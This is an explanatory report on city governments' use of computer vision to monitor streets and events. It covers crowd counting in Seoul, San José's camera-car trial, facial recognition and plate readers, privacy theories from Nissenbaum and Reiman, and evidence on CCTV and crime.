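# Government Use of Computer Vision to Monitor Public Spaces and Community Events: Privacy and Ethical Risks

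## What city camera analysis does

Computer vision is software that extracts information from images or video, such as how many people are in view. City governments run it on footage of streets, parks, stations and event grounds. *Urban-Semantic Computer Vision* (Vanky and Le, 2023) lists traffic management, pedestrian counts, public safety and infrastructure upkeep among the urban uses of computer vision. Using software to automatically scan security camera footage and flag events such as crowding or intrusion is called algorithmic video surveillance, or VSA in the French debate.

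The same camera can be used to count cyclists or to search for a wanted man. Its use depends on how the images are processed, so anyone judging a proposal needs to know the processing steps and which step the proposal stops at.

### From image to identity

A camera produces a stream of still frames, typically 25 or 30 a second. A city may record the stream and keep it for days or months, or pass each frame to analysis software and delete it immediately. A recording on its own holds roughly what a bystander could have seen from the same spot, and it is of little use until somebody watches it.

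Detection means finding whether a person, vehicle or object is in an image, and where. For each frame, the software returns a list of boxes, each with a label ("person", "bicycle") and a score for how well the contents fit the label. The operator chooses the minimum score that counts as a detection. A lower minimum picks up more people standing in shadow but also mistakes more objects, such as lamp posts, for people. A city that wants only a count can then discard the frame and keep a line of text, such as "camera 12, 14:05, 31 people", from which nobody could identify the people counted.

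Tracking follows a person or vehicle from frame to frame within one camera's view. The software compares the boxes around detected people and vehicles in successive frames, by position and appearance, and gives each matching series a temporary number. Most counts of passers-by depend on this, since at 25 frames a second a man who stands still for a minute would otherwise be counted 1,500 times. Tracking also produces a path for each person or vehicle, with its direction, speed and waiting time. If the system stores these paths as well as totals, it has a record of what an individual did, for instance that somebody stood outside a clinic for six minutes before going in.

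Traffic departments use these early steps most. *Washington DC deploys AI to monitor AVs* (Andrews, 2026) reports that the city's roadside AI will compare the behaviour of driverless cars with that of human drivers. According to the City of San José's *SMART Curbs*, the city plans more than 500 streaming cameras for the next stage of a kerb-management trial downtown, where delivery drivers, buses, cyclists and pedestrians compete for space.

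In a packed crowd, people hide one another, and software that draws a box around each person fails. Density estimation instead estimates how many heads fall in each small patch of the image and adds up the patches. Dividing the total by the area of ground in view gives people per square metre. Asia Business Daily reported that street displays near Gangnam Station in Seoul turn green at two people or fewer per square metre, yellow at three to four, and red at five or more, when loudspeakers also broadcast crowd-control announcements. On a 200-square-metre stretch of pavement, red starts at about 1,000 people.

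Seoul's city government adopted crowd counting after a crush killed almost 160 people during Halloween festivities in 2022. The Star's *Seoul to adopt crowd alert to avoid repeat of Halloween tragedy* (2023) describes a plan for software that alerts disaster safety teams at ward offices. Seongdong district connected 60 cameras and also sends its warnings to the city, fire stations and police, according to Asia Business Daily's *Seongdong-gu, Smart Crowd Safety Management for Christmas and Year-End Holidays*. Dongdaemun district has piloted crowd monitoring for traditional markets and festival venues, Herald Business reported. The operator of Seoul World Cup Stadium plans to supplement its cameras with lidar, which maps a space in three dimensions with laser pulses, according to Korea Times' *Seoul to deploy AI technology to monitor expressways, crowded stadiums*.

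A density figure contains almost no information about any one person. Vanky and Le complain that nearly all urban uses of computer vision reduce city life to simple measures like this, which don't capture what people are doing in a place or why. This lack of detail makes the measures less useful to planners but more appealing to people worried about privacy.

Re-identification means recognising the same person on different cameras or at different times from clothing, build or gait, without knowing their name. The software converts each cropped picture of a person into a list of numbers, designed so that pictures of the same person give similar lists. It then ranks stored pictures by how closely their lists match that of the person being searched for. Linking the matches gives the city a record of that person's route across town. A single ticket scan or card payment at a known place and time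 can then put a name to every sighting on the route.

Re-identification often relies on attribute classification, in which software labels a person's visible traits. Veritone, an American company, sells a tool called Track that finds people by body size, gender, hair, clothing, shoes and accessories. The AI Incident Database includes MIT Technology Review's account of a demonstration. Biometric Update's *US police tracking people using AI that identifies non-biometric attributes* reports that customers include state and local police and that federal attorneys have used the tool in criminal investigations. It describes Track as a way around bans on facial recognition. Banning face matching does not by itself stop a city's police from following a person from camera to camera.

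Other labels describe conduct. The system analyzes a short stretch of video and attaches a word such as "loitering" to a time and place. *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches* (Corvin, 2026) reports on 1,200 logs in which police used loitering labels to pull footage of people in cars and on foot from cameras supplied by Flock Safety, a large American vendor. Standing around is usually lawful, but the label creates a record of it that an officer can retrieve.

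Identification links a person on camera to a name, or to something that leads to one. Facial recognition can do this live as people pass or later on recorded footage. The software converts a face into a numerical template, compares it with each template on file, and reports a match if the similarity is above a chosen threshold. To find one listed person in a live crowd, it has to process every face it can detect. The system stores the list and a log of matches, and may also keep everyone else's templates, depending on its settings. Mumbai, for example, plans to add facial recognition and number plate reading to its camera network by February 2027 as part of an upgrade costing about 21 billion rupees, according to Hindustan Times' *Mumbai CCTV network to get AI upgrade with facial recognition* (2026).

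A plate reader is a camera system that reads vehicle number plates and stores each sighting in a searchable database. San Diego's readers record the plate, time, date and location, and sometimes the make, model and colour (City of San Diego, 2025). Many months of sightings can show where a driver sleeps, works and prays. When two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and EFF, sued San José in 2025, the city had nearly 500 readers and kept the data for a year. The readers recorded 2.6 million vehicles in one month, according to *ACLU and EFF Sue a City Blanketed With Flock Surveillance Cameras* (Ban the Cams, 2025), a campaign site's summary of the case.

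The newest step is text search of stored video. *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models* (Stanley, 2025) explains that older software recognised only the types of object engineers had trained it on, a laborious process repeated for each type. Vision-language models, which combine image recognition with the general knowledge of a system like ChatGPT, let users type a description and find things the models were never trained to find. *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a Financial Times report in which the possible searches include two men handing over a bag, or a person who has changed clothes several times in a day. The older tools in that report offered a few dozen preset searches.

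Ordinary police departments already have free-form search of camera footage. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reports that officers have typed in phrases such as "person on skateboard", sometimes searching many hundreds of cameras at once. TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* reports that an officer can also mark out part of a city and leave the software running until a person who fits a description appears. Flock blocks some search terms related to race, ethnicity and religion, but some of the searches that 404 Media reviewed referred to race. The free-form search needs a full video camera, but Flock is also turning its plate readers into video cameras, as Stanley notes elsewhere.

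### Why this differs from a guard at a screen

If a control room shows 40 cameras on four screens and switches every ten seconds, each camera is visible for ten seconds and then hidden for ninety. Smart City Korea's *AI based Selective Monitoring System* (2023) cites this gap as a reason staff respond late to accidents. The remedy in Korea is software that checks every feed continuously and displays only those where something seems to be happening, which is a clear improvement for safety work. Daejeon, a large Korean city, bought such a system together with crowd-density monitoring for its festival sites, according to Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon City Prevents Crowd Density Accidents at Festival Sites with AI Monitoring*.

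Automated analysis also removes a cost barrier that used to protect people without legislation. As Stanley points out, no city would pay officers to stand on every corner noting who walked by with whom. He puts the price of analysing video with a commercial AI model at roughly 10 cents per hour of footage. At that rate, a city with 1,000 cameras could analyse all its footage around the clock for about $2,400 a day.

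Camera systems can also store detections with times and places. A guard who notices a woman in a red coat at noon cannot say where she was at nine, but an operator can search the stored detections and find out in seconds. If the city keeps the video itself, analysts can later search it for things nobody had thought to look for when it was recorded. The intrusiveness of a recording therefore depends on the best software available at any time before the city deletes it, which may be much better than the software available when it was made.

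### San José's camera car

In December 2023, San José, California, began a trial in which a city-owned Toyota with half a dozen small cameras drove through the south of the city, and four companies ran the footage through their own software. Governing's *San Jose Is Using AI to Detect Homeless Camps. Will It Work?* reported in 2024 that the targets included potholes, rubbish, graffiti and parking violations, as well as cars and recreational vehicles (RVs) with people living in them. One company's software looked for litter on the road, lines of parked RVs and out-of-place objects, such as a coffee maker on a dashboard.

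US DOT's *Road Safety Conditions Pilot in California Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a 97 per cent detection rate for potholes but only 12.5 per cent accuracy in identifying vehicles that people were sleeping in. Potholes are directly visible, whereas identifying these vehicles meant inferring people's circumstances from their belongings. City officials said they wanted to know where to send outreach teams. Advocates for homeless people feared that the city would use the same map to send tow trucks. At the time, the council was working on RV bans near schools and new tow-away zones.

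The City of San José's *Data Usage Protocols & Public Comment* forbids using the data to identify individuals or to monitor people engaged in lawful activity. The authorised uses cover parking violations, abandoned vehicles, road damage, waste and graffiti, with no mention of lived-in vehicles. The police may not actively monitor the data, but they may request stored footage, and the city allowed itself up to a month to blur or delete identifying details. Even with faces and number plates blurred, RV residents' belongings can still identify them. One resident told Governing that she worried about people gawking at the boxes and potted plants outside her home.

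San José dropped tent and encampment detection from the trial, citing limited capacity and privacy concerns, though US DOT also records worries that the rubbish detector was mistaking encampments for debris. The City of San José's *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy* (2025), which announced an extension to street sweepers, still included lived-in vehicles among the targets. Data-Smart City Solutions' *Fellowship Field Notes*, a more recent account by a fellow working in the city government, mentions only potholes, graffiti and illegal dumping as examples. The software seems to work on those ordinary targets, flagging nearly 70 per cent of problems before residents reported them, according to StateScoop's *San Jose, California, reports success with AI-powered streets pilot projects*.

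Nearby cities have begun using AI cameras for enforcement. Code enforcement officers in Rancho Cordova drive vehicles with AI cameras (CBS News, *Rancho Cordova deploys AI cameras to find code violations across the city*, 2026), and Sacramento uses them against drivers who block bike lanes (CBS News, *AI cameras now being used to assist Sacramento parking enforcement*, 2026).

### An invented festival

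In this invented example, a city expects 50,000 visitors at a one-day street festival. The events department proposes 40 cameras, with the stated aim of preventing dangerous crowding. A vendor supplies the software and may hold the data on its own servers. The police share the control room, and neighbouring forces or national agencies may ask for access later. Residents of the street will pass the cameras every time they leave home. Visitors who object can stay away if they hear about the cameras in time, but many come from elsewhere and have no vote in the city.

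The events department could ask for counts only. A small computer beside each camera estimates the crowd density in its zone every ten seconds, sends the number to the control room and deletes the frame. When a zone gets too crowded, stewards hold people back or open a side street. After twelve hours the city has 172,800 numbers and no pictures. Nobody can find a particular visitor in those numbers, but the cameras did briefly capture faces, and a change of settings could have saved the images.

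If the city stored the video it used for counting, it would get the same warnings but also keep 480 hours of footage. The city might want the footage to investigate an injury or check why an alert failed, but an officer could also use it to look for everyone who wore a certain T-shirt or stood near a certain stall. At Stanley's price, running the entire day's footage through an AI model would cost about $48.

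A system that added face matching to counting would compare visitors' faces all day with a list, probably supplied by the police. The list might include missing children, people banned from the event or people wanted for arrest, and someone would have to decide which of these groups to include. Officers would receive alerts with names and could stop people based on them. The density figures would be the same as with counting alone.

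## The ethical objections and the replies to them

The three versions of the invented festival differ mainly in what the city learns about the people in the street. Defenders of cameras answer objections by saying that those people were in the street, where everybody could see them. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (1998), in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age*, calls this the "knock-down" argument because philosophers, judges and companies had so often treated it as decisive. Under this argument, a woman who walks downtown in a red sweater has revealed nothing sensitive and has not tried to hide the sweater. She cannot expect passers-by to look away, forget the sweater or keep quiet about it, and a rule forcing them to would unreasonably limit their freedom.

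### Privacy in a public place

Nissenbaum grants that people may look at others in public, but she denies that this gives them permission to do anything else with what they see. Shoppers accept that others will glance into their trolleys, but they have not agreed to let the supermarket record the contents and sell the list. The law already distinguishes showing something from giving it up; for example, anyone may read a published novel, but copyright stops them from reprinting it.

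Her own case for privacy in public rests on four premises:

1. Every social setting has norms, mostly unwritten, about which information belongs there and where it may go next.
2. Streets and squares have such norms too, as people notice when a stranger in a square asks for their name.
3. Routine recording takes information out of the setting where people revealed it and puts it into others.
4. At least some of these norms protect something valuable, such as a person's ability to decide who knows her and how well.

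If all four hold, recording people in public can wrong them even when it captures nothing intimate. Nissenbaum calls respecting the norms "contextual integrity". She borrows an example from the philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman, in which a woman is active in the gay pride movement in San Francisco but says nothing about her sexuality to her family and colleagues in Sacramento. Thousands of strangers have seen her at gay pride events, but she would still have reason to feel wronged if somebody confronted her about it at work.

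In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) distinguished norms about what information is appropriate in a setting from norms about how it may be shared, and concluded that public surveillance can amount to injustice and even tyranny. In later work, she described any transfer of information by five features: whom it concerns, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is and on what terms it is shared. Suppose a steward at the invented festival sees on a screen that a man has collapsed, and calls an ambulance. A month later, an immigration officer obtains the same footage. The recipient and the terms have changed, and the man could fairly object to those changes.

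The fourth premise is the weakest because norms shift. Once people are used to cameras, a new camera may breach no norm, so a city could defeat the objection by ignoring it for long enough. *Privacy Nicks* (Hartzog, 2024) describes a surveillance spiral that privacy law has so far failed to stop. Nissenbaum recognized the problem of shifting norms in 1998 and replied that a norm has moral weight only if it protects something beyond current convention. In *Privacy in Context*, excerpted by the university technology consortium Internet2, she proposes comparing an established practice with the new one by how well each serves the values of the setting.

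Some cameras do well on that comparison. Counting heads at a festival serves the purposes of the people there, including safety, and may serve them better than relying on stewards alone. Matching faces against a police list serves a different purpose, so the city would have to defend it separately. Contextual integrity therefore gives no reason to reject all cameras, but it does defeat the claim that whatever is visible may be used for any purpose. Applying it still takes considerable judgement, because Nissenbaum left courts and later theorists to work out which public surveillance violates privacy.

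### Scattered sightings and linked records

In another of Nissenbaum's examples, one person notices a tall blond man in chinos and a blue polo shirt on 4 April 1997. A second sees him buy three cases of wine, a third overhears him discussing his son's progress with a teacher, and a fourth sees him on a march for gay and lesbian rights. None of the four has intruded on him. But anyone who held all four observations in one file would know more about him than many of his acquaintances do.

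Jeffrey Reiman (1995), in *Driving to the Panopticon*, applied this reasoning to planned road systems that would log where cars went and when. He argues that people's privacy depends partly on locked doors and drawn curtains, and partly on their public acts being scattered over many places and times, so that no single witness sees them all. A system that collects those acts and makes them visible from a single point removes this second kind of privacy, even if no one looks into a home.

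Linked sightings also support inferences that a single sighting would not. They can show where a driver sleeps and prays. Six visits to a cancer clinic can suggest an illness, and two cars regularly parked overnight at one address can suggest a relationship. For this reason, Reiman warns against judging each database separately. Each looks tolerable while people can still avoid it by going somewhere else, but each new one leaves fewer places to go.

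Hartzog and Selinger (2015), in *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity*, argue that surveillance makes information less obscure by reducing the effort needed to find or understand it. Obscure information is fairly safe because most people, including officials, will not make that effort without a good reason. A determined investigator can still get it, but Hartzog and Selinger do not see that as a defect, since they think the debate about government surveillance is mostly about keeping it possible but hard. Their account applies to both plate readers and facial recognition. Plate readers worry people because they accumulate sightings, and facial recognition because faces are hard to hide or change, but both make a person much easier to find.

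Supporters of cameras reply that a police officer may lawfully stand in a public street, watch who goes by and write it down. They argue that a camera records what the officer would have seen, so using one is no more wrong than posting the officer there. American judges have reasoned similarly. Hartzog and Selinger cite a 1983 ruling that a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in his movements, since anyone could have seen them.

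The comparison is fair for one camera that stores footage only briefly. It becomes less fair as cameras are added, because acts that are permissible individually can be wrong in combination. A man who happens to walk behind a woman for one block has done nothing wrong, but if he does it every day for a year he is stalking her. The city's wage bill also limited how much officers could watch, as Stanley described. The legal scholar Harry Surden, whom Hartzog and Selinger discuss, calls such practical limits structural rights, and they can disappear without any legislature voting to remove them.

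Hartzog and Selinger report Heidi Reamer Anderson's complaint that defenders of obscurity exaggerate the harm of exposure and undervalue its benefits. They also report Anita Allen's view that electronic records have already almost eliminated obscurity. Allen may be right about the trend, but that gives a city no reason to add to those records.

A harder problem is where to draw the line, since obscurity comes in degrees. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor, has drafted limits based on time. Police could watch a particular person in public for up to 20 minutes in total on their own good-faith judgement. Up to 48 hours would require reasonable suspicion and a court order, and anything longer would require probable cause and a warrant, with exceptions for emergencies. These numbers are arbitrary, as speed limits are, but without any numbers, surveillance would be limited only by what the software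 can do.

### Power that nobody has to use

Reiman thinks residents lose something even if the police keep the footage and never search it. The Panopticon of his title was Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison with its cells in a ring around a guard post, so that one guard could see every inmate. Bentham realised, and Michel Foucault later emphasised, that the design works even when the guard post is empty, because inmates who know they are visible control themselves. Reiman expects whole populations to respond similarly, drifting towards safe and conventional behaviour. Researchers have since tried to measure this chilling effect.

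Republican political philosophy, whose best-known modern defender is Philip Pettit, holds that a person is unfree whenever somebody else can interfere in her life at will, with nothing to stop them. A slave with a kind master may go years without an unwelcome order but is still a slave. An agency that can reconstruct anyone's movements without a reason or another body's permission has this kind of power over everyone in the city. They are less free as a result, even if the agency behaves impeccably and nobody feels or acts differently. Reiman does not use republican terms, but he comes close to this view when he says the value of privacy lies in other people not having access to us "at their discretion".

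Governments hold many dangerous powers. Police officers carry weapons and tax offices know what everybody earns, but few people call this domination where courts, auditors and voters can hold the officials to account. Republican theorists can accept this, since they object to unchecked power. Their objection then becomes a demand for checks that the agency cannot waive. A police chief's promise not to look would not meet this demand, but a record of every search might, if an outsider reads it and a court can act on it.

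Reiman is less confident that rules can protect privacy. He distinguishes formal protections, such as laws and manners, from material ones, such as walls, distance and the practical difficulty of intruding. When Thomas Hobbes was defending absolute monarchy in the seventeenth century, it took about a week to cross England from west to east. Reiman argues that an absolute king therefore had less ability to invade his subjects' lives than an American president has, even with all the safeguards of the constitution.

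His contrast between material and formal protection helps assess the claim that software which only counts people intrudes less than a human watcher. A steward at the invented festival may recognise a neighbour, notice whom he is with and tell others, whereas a counter that deletes every frame gives nobody that information. The claim is right if the device has no means of storing or sending pictures, because visitors then have a material protection. If a change of settings would save the images, the protection is only formal, and nobody in the crowd can tell which setting is on.

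### Who carries the burden

One objection is that a public programme is unfair if it puts its heaviest burdens on people who get little of the benefit and had little say in the decision. Most people who walk past a city camera never hear of it again, but the same sighting can harm others. In San José's camera-car trial, a homeowner might get a pothole repaired, while a family living in an RV had reason to fear being towed. A licence plate reading that has no consequences for a citizen may lead to a migrant's detention if a national agency obtains it. People who sleep outdoors also can't go somewhere else to be unobserved, which Reiman thought was the remedy that made any single system tolerable.

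The choice of sites can make this worse. The College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)*, an evidence summary for British police, notes that crime reporting and recording rose in some areas after cameras arrived, which suggests that cameras reveal offences that would otherwise have gone unreported. A district that already has cameras can therefore look more criminal than an unwatched district where people behave the same way. If a city places cameras by recorded crime, the figures will seem to justify adding more in the district that already has them.

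A serious reply is that districts with the most crime also have the most victims, and that leaving poor neighbourhoods unprotected would be unjust too. Software that processes everyone who passes may be fairer than an officer who chooses whom to watch. This reply is convincing where the cameras protect the people they film, but not where that protection is doubtful or the city uses the footage for another purpose, such as clearing vehicles. Filming everyone does not guarantee fairness, because an operator still chooses whom to search for and may use race in the search, as some Flock users did.

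Slobogin, as summarised by Hartzog and Selinger, would have courts generally defer to a law that authorises searches of a whole group if that group has meaningful access to the legislative process and officials apply the law even-handedly. A festival camera that films councillors' families along with everyone else meets this test fairly well. Software that looks for tents or lived-in vehicles does badly, because the people inside have little influence at city hall. Migrants without citizenship are in a similar position, since they usually cannot vote for the officials who decide.

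### Being marked as suspicious

Software that flags abnormal behaviour needs a definition of normal, which comes either from the most common patterns in the data or from a list that a vendor or police department wrote. A man with nowhere to go, a street trader or somebody with an unusual walk may not fit that definition despite having done nothing wrong. The objection is that singling such people out for official attention wrongs them even if no officer arrives. Reiman would call it an insult, apart from any risk it carries, because people under observation learn that they are "someone else's data". Nissenbaum makes a related point about commercial profiles, which let a company pick people out as a likely means to its own ends.

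Guards and officers sort people too, often by prejudices they would never write down. A software label only prompts a person to look, and a city can test the software on thousands of clips, which it can hardly do with a guard. This reply is good for labels that describe a danger, such as a person on the railway tracks, but much weaker for "loitering". Greater accuracy would not help there, because the person labelled really was standing there. Unequal error rates between groups would make the wrong worse, but they are not its source. The label also lasts longer than a guard's glance, and a supervisor can at least ask a guard why he looked.

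### Whether cameras make people safer

Residents are entitled to the city's protection from assault, theft and crowd crushes, so refusing to install cameras can also harm people. Reiman, who thinks privacy is essential to a free society, concedes that privacy makes wrongdoers harder to catch and has helped hide abuse within families. The weight the safety argument deserves depends on how much the cameras improve safety.

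The main evidence on crime comes from *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019), which pooled 76 evaluations from 40 years of research. Each evaluation compared crime before and after cameras were installed, both in the area with cameras and in a control area without them. The College of Policing gives the pooled results as follows.

| Setting or offence | Evaluations | Crime with cameras, compared with control areas |
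|---|---|---|
| All | 76 | 13% lower |
| Car parks | 8 | 37% lower |
| Residential areas | 16 | 12% lower |
| Town and city centres | 33 | No significant difference |
| Drug offences | 6 | 20% lower |
| Vehicle crime | 23 | 14% lower |
| Property crime | 22 | 14% lower |
| Violent crime | 29 | No significant difference |
| Disorder | 6 | No significant difference |

Only six of the 50 evaluations that looked for displacement found that cameras had moved crime elsewhere. Schemes with live monitoring reduced crime by 15 per cent, while those without it had no significant effect. Cameras combined with several other measures, such as lighting and fencing, were associated with a 34 per cent fall in crime, but cameras on their own were not associated with a significant fall. Piza and colleagues support the continued use of cameras but advise cities to target them narrowly at vehicle and property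 crime and not to rely on them alone.

These figures are less certain than they look. Gaffney, Jolliffe and White (2023), in *CCTV Toolkit technical report*, used another method to convert the same pooled result into a percentage and got 10.1 per cent instead of 13. They estimated that violent crime fell by 3.7 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. The College of Policing rates the evidence of an overall effect as very strong, but Gaffney and colleagues scored the review "low" on a standard checklist for reviews, partly because it did not assess the risk of bias in the individual evaluations. They also note that results varied widely between evaluations, so the average is a poor guide to the effect on any particular street.

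Even the finding about car parks is open to doubt. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Video Surveillance of Public Places* compares five reviews, including one from 2017 that accepted only randomised and natural experiments and found seven. These showed crime falling by 24 to 28 per cent in public streets and urban subway stations, mostly through fewer property crimes, but no effect in parking facilities. This is nearly the reverse of the larger review's pattern. The experiments have the stronger design, but the larger review has far more cases, so a careful city would not rely heavily on either pattern.

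None of this evidence shows what automated analysis adds. Gaffney and colleagues define "active monitoring" in these evaluations as people watching a live feed, and the evaluations pooled in 2019 predate the current generation of software. The Victorian Government in Australia, summarising the review for local councils, says that newer technologies might improve monitoring but that nobody had yet tested their effectiveness. Software may help, since live watching seems to matter and software can watch every feed at once, but only if somebody can respond to what it detects. Gaffney and colleagues describe an earlier study of 13 English schemes in which control-room staff often had no direct line to the police. When these staff saw a crime, they rang the emergency number and got no priority over other callers.

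This research does not cover crowd safety, because the reviewers measured only crime. The events department in the invented festival therefore cannot use the 13 per cent figure to support density warnings, and a finding that cameras do little to reduce violence does not count against those warnings. The crime evidence would be relevant if the police wanted to add face matching to prevent assaults, but it would give them little support.

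### Questions for a programme

In *Murky Conceptual Waters*, the sociologist Gary Marx argues for asking 29 questions about any form of surveillance. The objections above yield a shorter list of questions that a city can ask about a proposal before signing a contract.

1. What danger does the programme address, and what evidence is there that this method reduces it in this kind of place? Results from car parks are weak support for cameras at a street festival.
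2. Who will receive the information, and would the people in the street expect them to have it? In the invented festival, stewards pass easily and immigration officers do not.
3. What could somebody learn about one person by joining this record to the others that the city holds or can obtain?
4. How many officers would it take to do the same work by hand, and would the council have paid for them? If the answer is no, the programme gives the city a new power, and officials should defend it as one.
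5. Who can look up a person's movements without asking anybody else's permission, and who would find out if they did?
6. Which of the promised protections depend on a rule, and which on what the equipment is physically able to do?
7. Who will bear the stops, fines and removals that follow from the footage? Do the same people get the extra safety, and did they have a say?
8. What does the software treat as abnormal, who chose that definition, and how can a person whom it marks find out and object?

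## Defining the purpose and choosing the least intrusive method

A city can say what danger a programme addresses, and whether the method works, only if its aim is specific enough to fail. "Safety" is too vague for that. A vendor can claim that almost any camera serves it, and no result would prove the vendor wrong. "Insight" is worse, since it doesn't even name a danger. Four questions turn such an aim into a purpose that the city can test:

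1. Which decision will the output change?
2. Who takes that decision?
3. How quickly does that person need the output?
4. What would that person do without it?

At the invented festival, "keep visitors safe" might become "warn the crowd supervisor within a minute when a zone reaches four people per square metre, so she can stop more people from entering or open a side street." Without that warning, she relies on stewards to radio in when their area looks too full.

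The supervisor acts on crowd density, so she does not need names, ages or faces, and she has no reason to keep pictures until the evening. The stewards will be there anyway, so the cameras have to improve on their work. The events department could test this at a smaller event by comparing when the stewards radio in with when the software raises an alert. If the software is no earlier and catches nothing that the stewards miss, the city does not need it.

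Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), a decision by Italy's data protection authority, describes how a company owned by the city of Milan used two cameras and AI to count road users for planning. Traffic studies rarely need same-day results, so 15-minute totals were enough. The company told the authority that it needed only the number of people using each mode of transport, so the software labelled everyone on foot as a pedestrian and did not estimate sex or age. The French regulator distinguishes statistical uses like this one from operational uses, in which someone responds to what a camera detects.

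It helps to name one person who will use the system's output. *Beyond the Prototype* (Jasim and Mahyar, 2025) reviews a decade of building data displays for American local governments. Policymakers often wanted summaries, analysts wanted to read individual comments, and residents wanted to see action. These tools handled public comments rather than camera images, so the lesson applies only loosely, but a camera system meant to satisfy everyone will probably collect whatever its most demanding user wants.

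### Software that scores how a street looks

Software that scores a whole street scene, such as on how safe or beautiful people would find it, can be hard to justify under the purpose test even when its predictions are good. *Perceptive Visual Urban Analytics is Not (Yet) Suitable for Municipalities* (Alpherts, Ghebreab and colleagues, 2024) examines whether cities could use such scores. It distinguishes this software from pothole detectors, where officials have already decided what to look for and why it matters. A scoring model finds its own visual patterns by training on many images with known scores, so a planner has to work out what produced a score and whether the city could change it.

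The researchers linked 323,124 street panoramas of Amsterdam to house prices, which they chose as an objective measure related to how liveable an area is. They deliberately avoided crime rates, which earlier work had used, as potentially harmful. They then compared three methods:

- The oldest method groups small patches of image that distinguish expensive areas from cheap ones.
- A neural network predicts the price class from four views around the camera car, and a separate technique produces a heat map of the regions that influenced the prediction.
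- Another network compares parts of each image with typical examples it has learned, so the explanation is part of the prediction.

The patches looked convincing, but some meant little. Parked cars appeared in both the expensive and the cheap groups, and the difference was mainly the angle of the parking bays rather than the value of the cars. A city would have little reason to expect that redrawing its parking bays would improve the neighbourhood. The neural network's heat maps were scattered over windows, lamp posts, bins and wheels.

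Alpherts and colleagues also showed the methods to municipal staff from Amsterdam and Rotterdam and to researchers in computer vision and responsible AI. They concluded that the methods were not ready for municipal use because the methods rely too heavily on accidental correlations and leave out what city experts know.

That conclusion covers three methods, none of which is a newer vision-language model. People's impressions of streets are also not random. *Do Vision–Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?* (2025) cites earlier work in which comparisons of paired street images produced stable average judgements of safety and appeal. But an average can hide disagreement between groups of residents. *Wildly Efficient* reports that global models still miss nuances in residents' views, and that collecting more ratings does not always produce a better model. A planner who walks the street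 with residents might learn whether to mend the lights or cut back a hedge, which even an accurate score for perceived safety would not show.

### Eight ways to observe a crowd

Once the city has defined its purpose, it can consider the available methods from least to most intrusive and choose the first that serves that purpose. European law has a similar requirement, called proportionality. The table orders the methods roughly by how much personal detail the equipment captures or keeps.

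| Method | What it can measure | What it leaks | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stewards and manual counts | Entries, queues, mood, people in distress | Whatever a steward remembers or repeats | Tired staff; a poor view over a packed crowd |
| Gate counters, such as light beams or turnstiles | Entries, exits, total inside | The time at which a lone person passed | Two people abreast can count as one; no view of where people gather |
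| Thermal or depth sensors | Numbers, positions, movement, even in the dark | Body outline, height, sometimes gait | Warm surroundings hide people from thermal sensors; people block one another from depth sensors mounted too low |
| Event cameras | Movement, direction, speed | Outlines and gait; partly recoverable images | People standing still almost disappear; very busy scenes overload the sensor |
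| Low-resolution video | Rough density and flow | Clothing colours, groups, routes | People merge into one another; staff may be able to raise the resolution |
| On-device processing that sends out only numbers | Counts, density, direction | Small counts, and images if the settings change | No picture with which to check a doubtful alert |
| Blurred video | Most visible behaviour | Clothing, build, gait, companions, route | The software misses some faces and plates |
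| Stored full video | Anything in view, including things nobody thought to look for | All of the above, plus faces | Theft, misuse, later searches |

The order in the table is not strict. In normal operation, on-device processing reveals less than a low-resolution recording does, but it comes lower in the table because its camera still captures a full image.

Simple methods have limits. In a survey of urban sensing, Brady, Schang and colleagues (2025), in *E-CHUM*, note that manual observation takes a great deal of time and that observers tend to miss patterns they are not looking for. Missed patterns matter less to a crowd supervisor, who knows what she is looking for. Gate counters' errors add up over the day. A counter that misses two arrivals in every hundred but no departures will undercount the people inside by 1,000 after 50,000 entries.

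Event cameras need more explanation, since they can sound like a way to watch people without taking pictures. An event camera records no frames. Each pixel stores the logarithm of the brightness at its last signal, *L*<sub>ref</sub>, and sends a new signal only when the current value *L* differs from it by more than a threshold *C*:

|*L* − *L*<sub>ref</sub>| > *C*

Each signal contains the pixel's two coordinates, the time, and a plus or minus sign for brighter or darker. If *C* is 0.2 in natural logarithms, a pixel sends a signal after brightness rises by about 22 per cent or falls by about 18 per cent. A person walking past produces a stream of signals along their outline, while the wall behind them produces almost none.

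These cameras cope well with glare and poor light, and they generate very little data when a scene is quiet. Their flaw for crowd safety is that a crowd packed too tightly to move may produce few signals when the supervisor most needs a warning.

Cameras that do not record ordinary pictures do not guarantee privacy. Software can reconstruct brightness images from their signals. Brady and colleagues report that it sometimes recovers people's appearance "to a surprising degree", and they call the cameras "privacy-enabling rather than intrinsically privacy-preserving". The protection depends on which signals the operator stores and for how long, where the processing happens, and which algorithms may run on the data. A city that keeps the raw signals should treat them like video.

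Systems meant to produce only numbers also tend to end up storing images, because somebody has to check the numbers. In Milan, the company's server analysed each frame for a twentieth of a second during normal counting, and staff could see only the totals. But the company had first recorded 150 hours of video over 27 days. Staff counted road users by hand in blurred samples of about 15 minutes and compared their totals with the software's. The company kept blurred footage for a week and selected clips for the whole project, to test new versions of the software on the same scenes. Its later street signs nevertheless told passers-by that images were deleted in real time.

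### Why blurred footage still identifies people

The Milan company argued that its blurred clips were anonymous and that normal counting involved no personal data, since a machine turned each image straight into a number. Garante Privacy rejected both claims. A computer must take in a clear image to count the people in it, and doing so for even a twentieth of a second is processing personal data.

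In assessing blurring, the authority defined identification broadly, to include singling someone out, linking records about them and inferring things about them, as well as finding their name. A blurred face leaves a person's build, clothes and position visible. The camera's location may show that they were outside a clinic or a school, and a news report or a witness can supply their name. A viewer might also use their clothes to follow them from one camera to the next. Companions can make a person recognisable too. For example, a man walking with twins and a three-legged dog is easy to recognise even with his face blurred.

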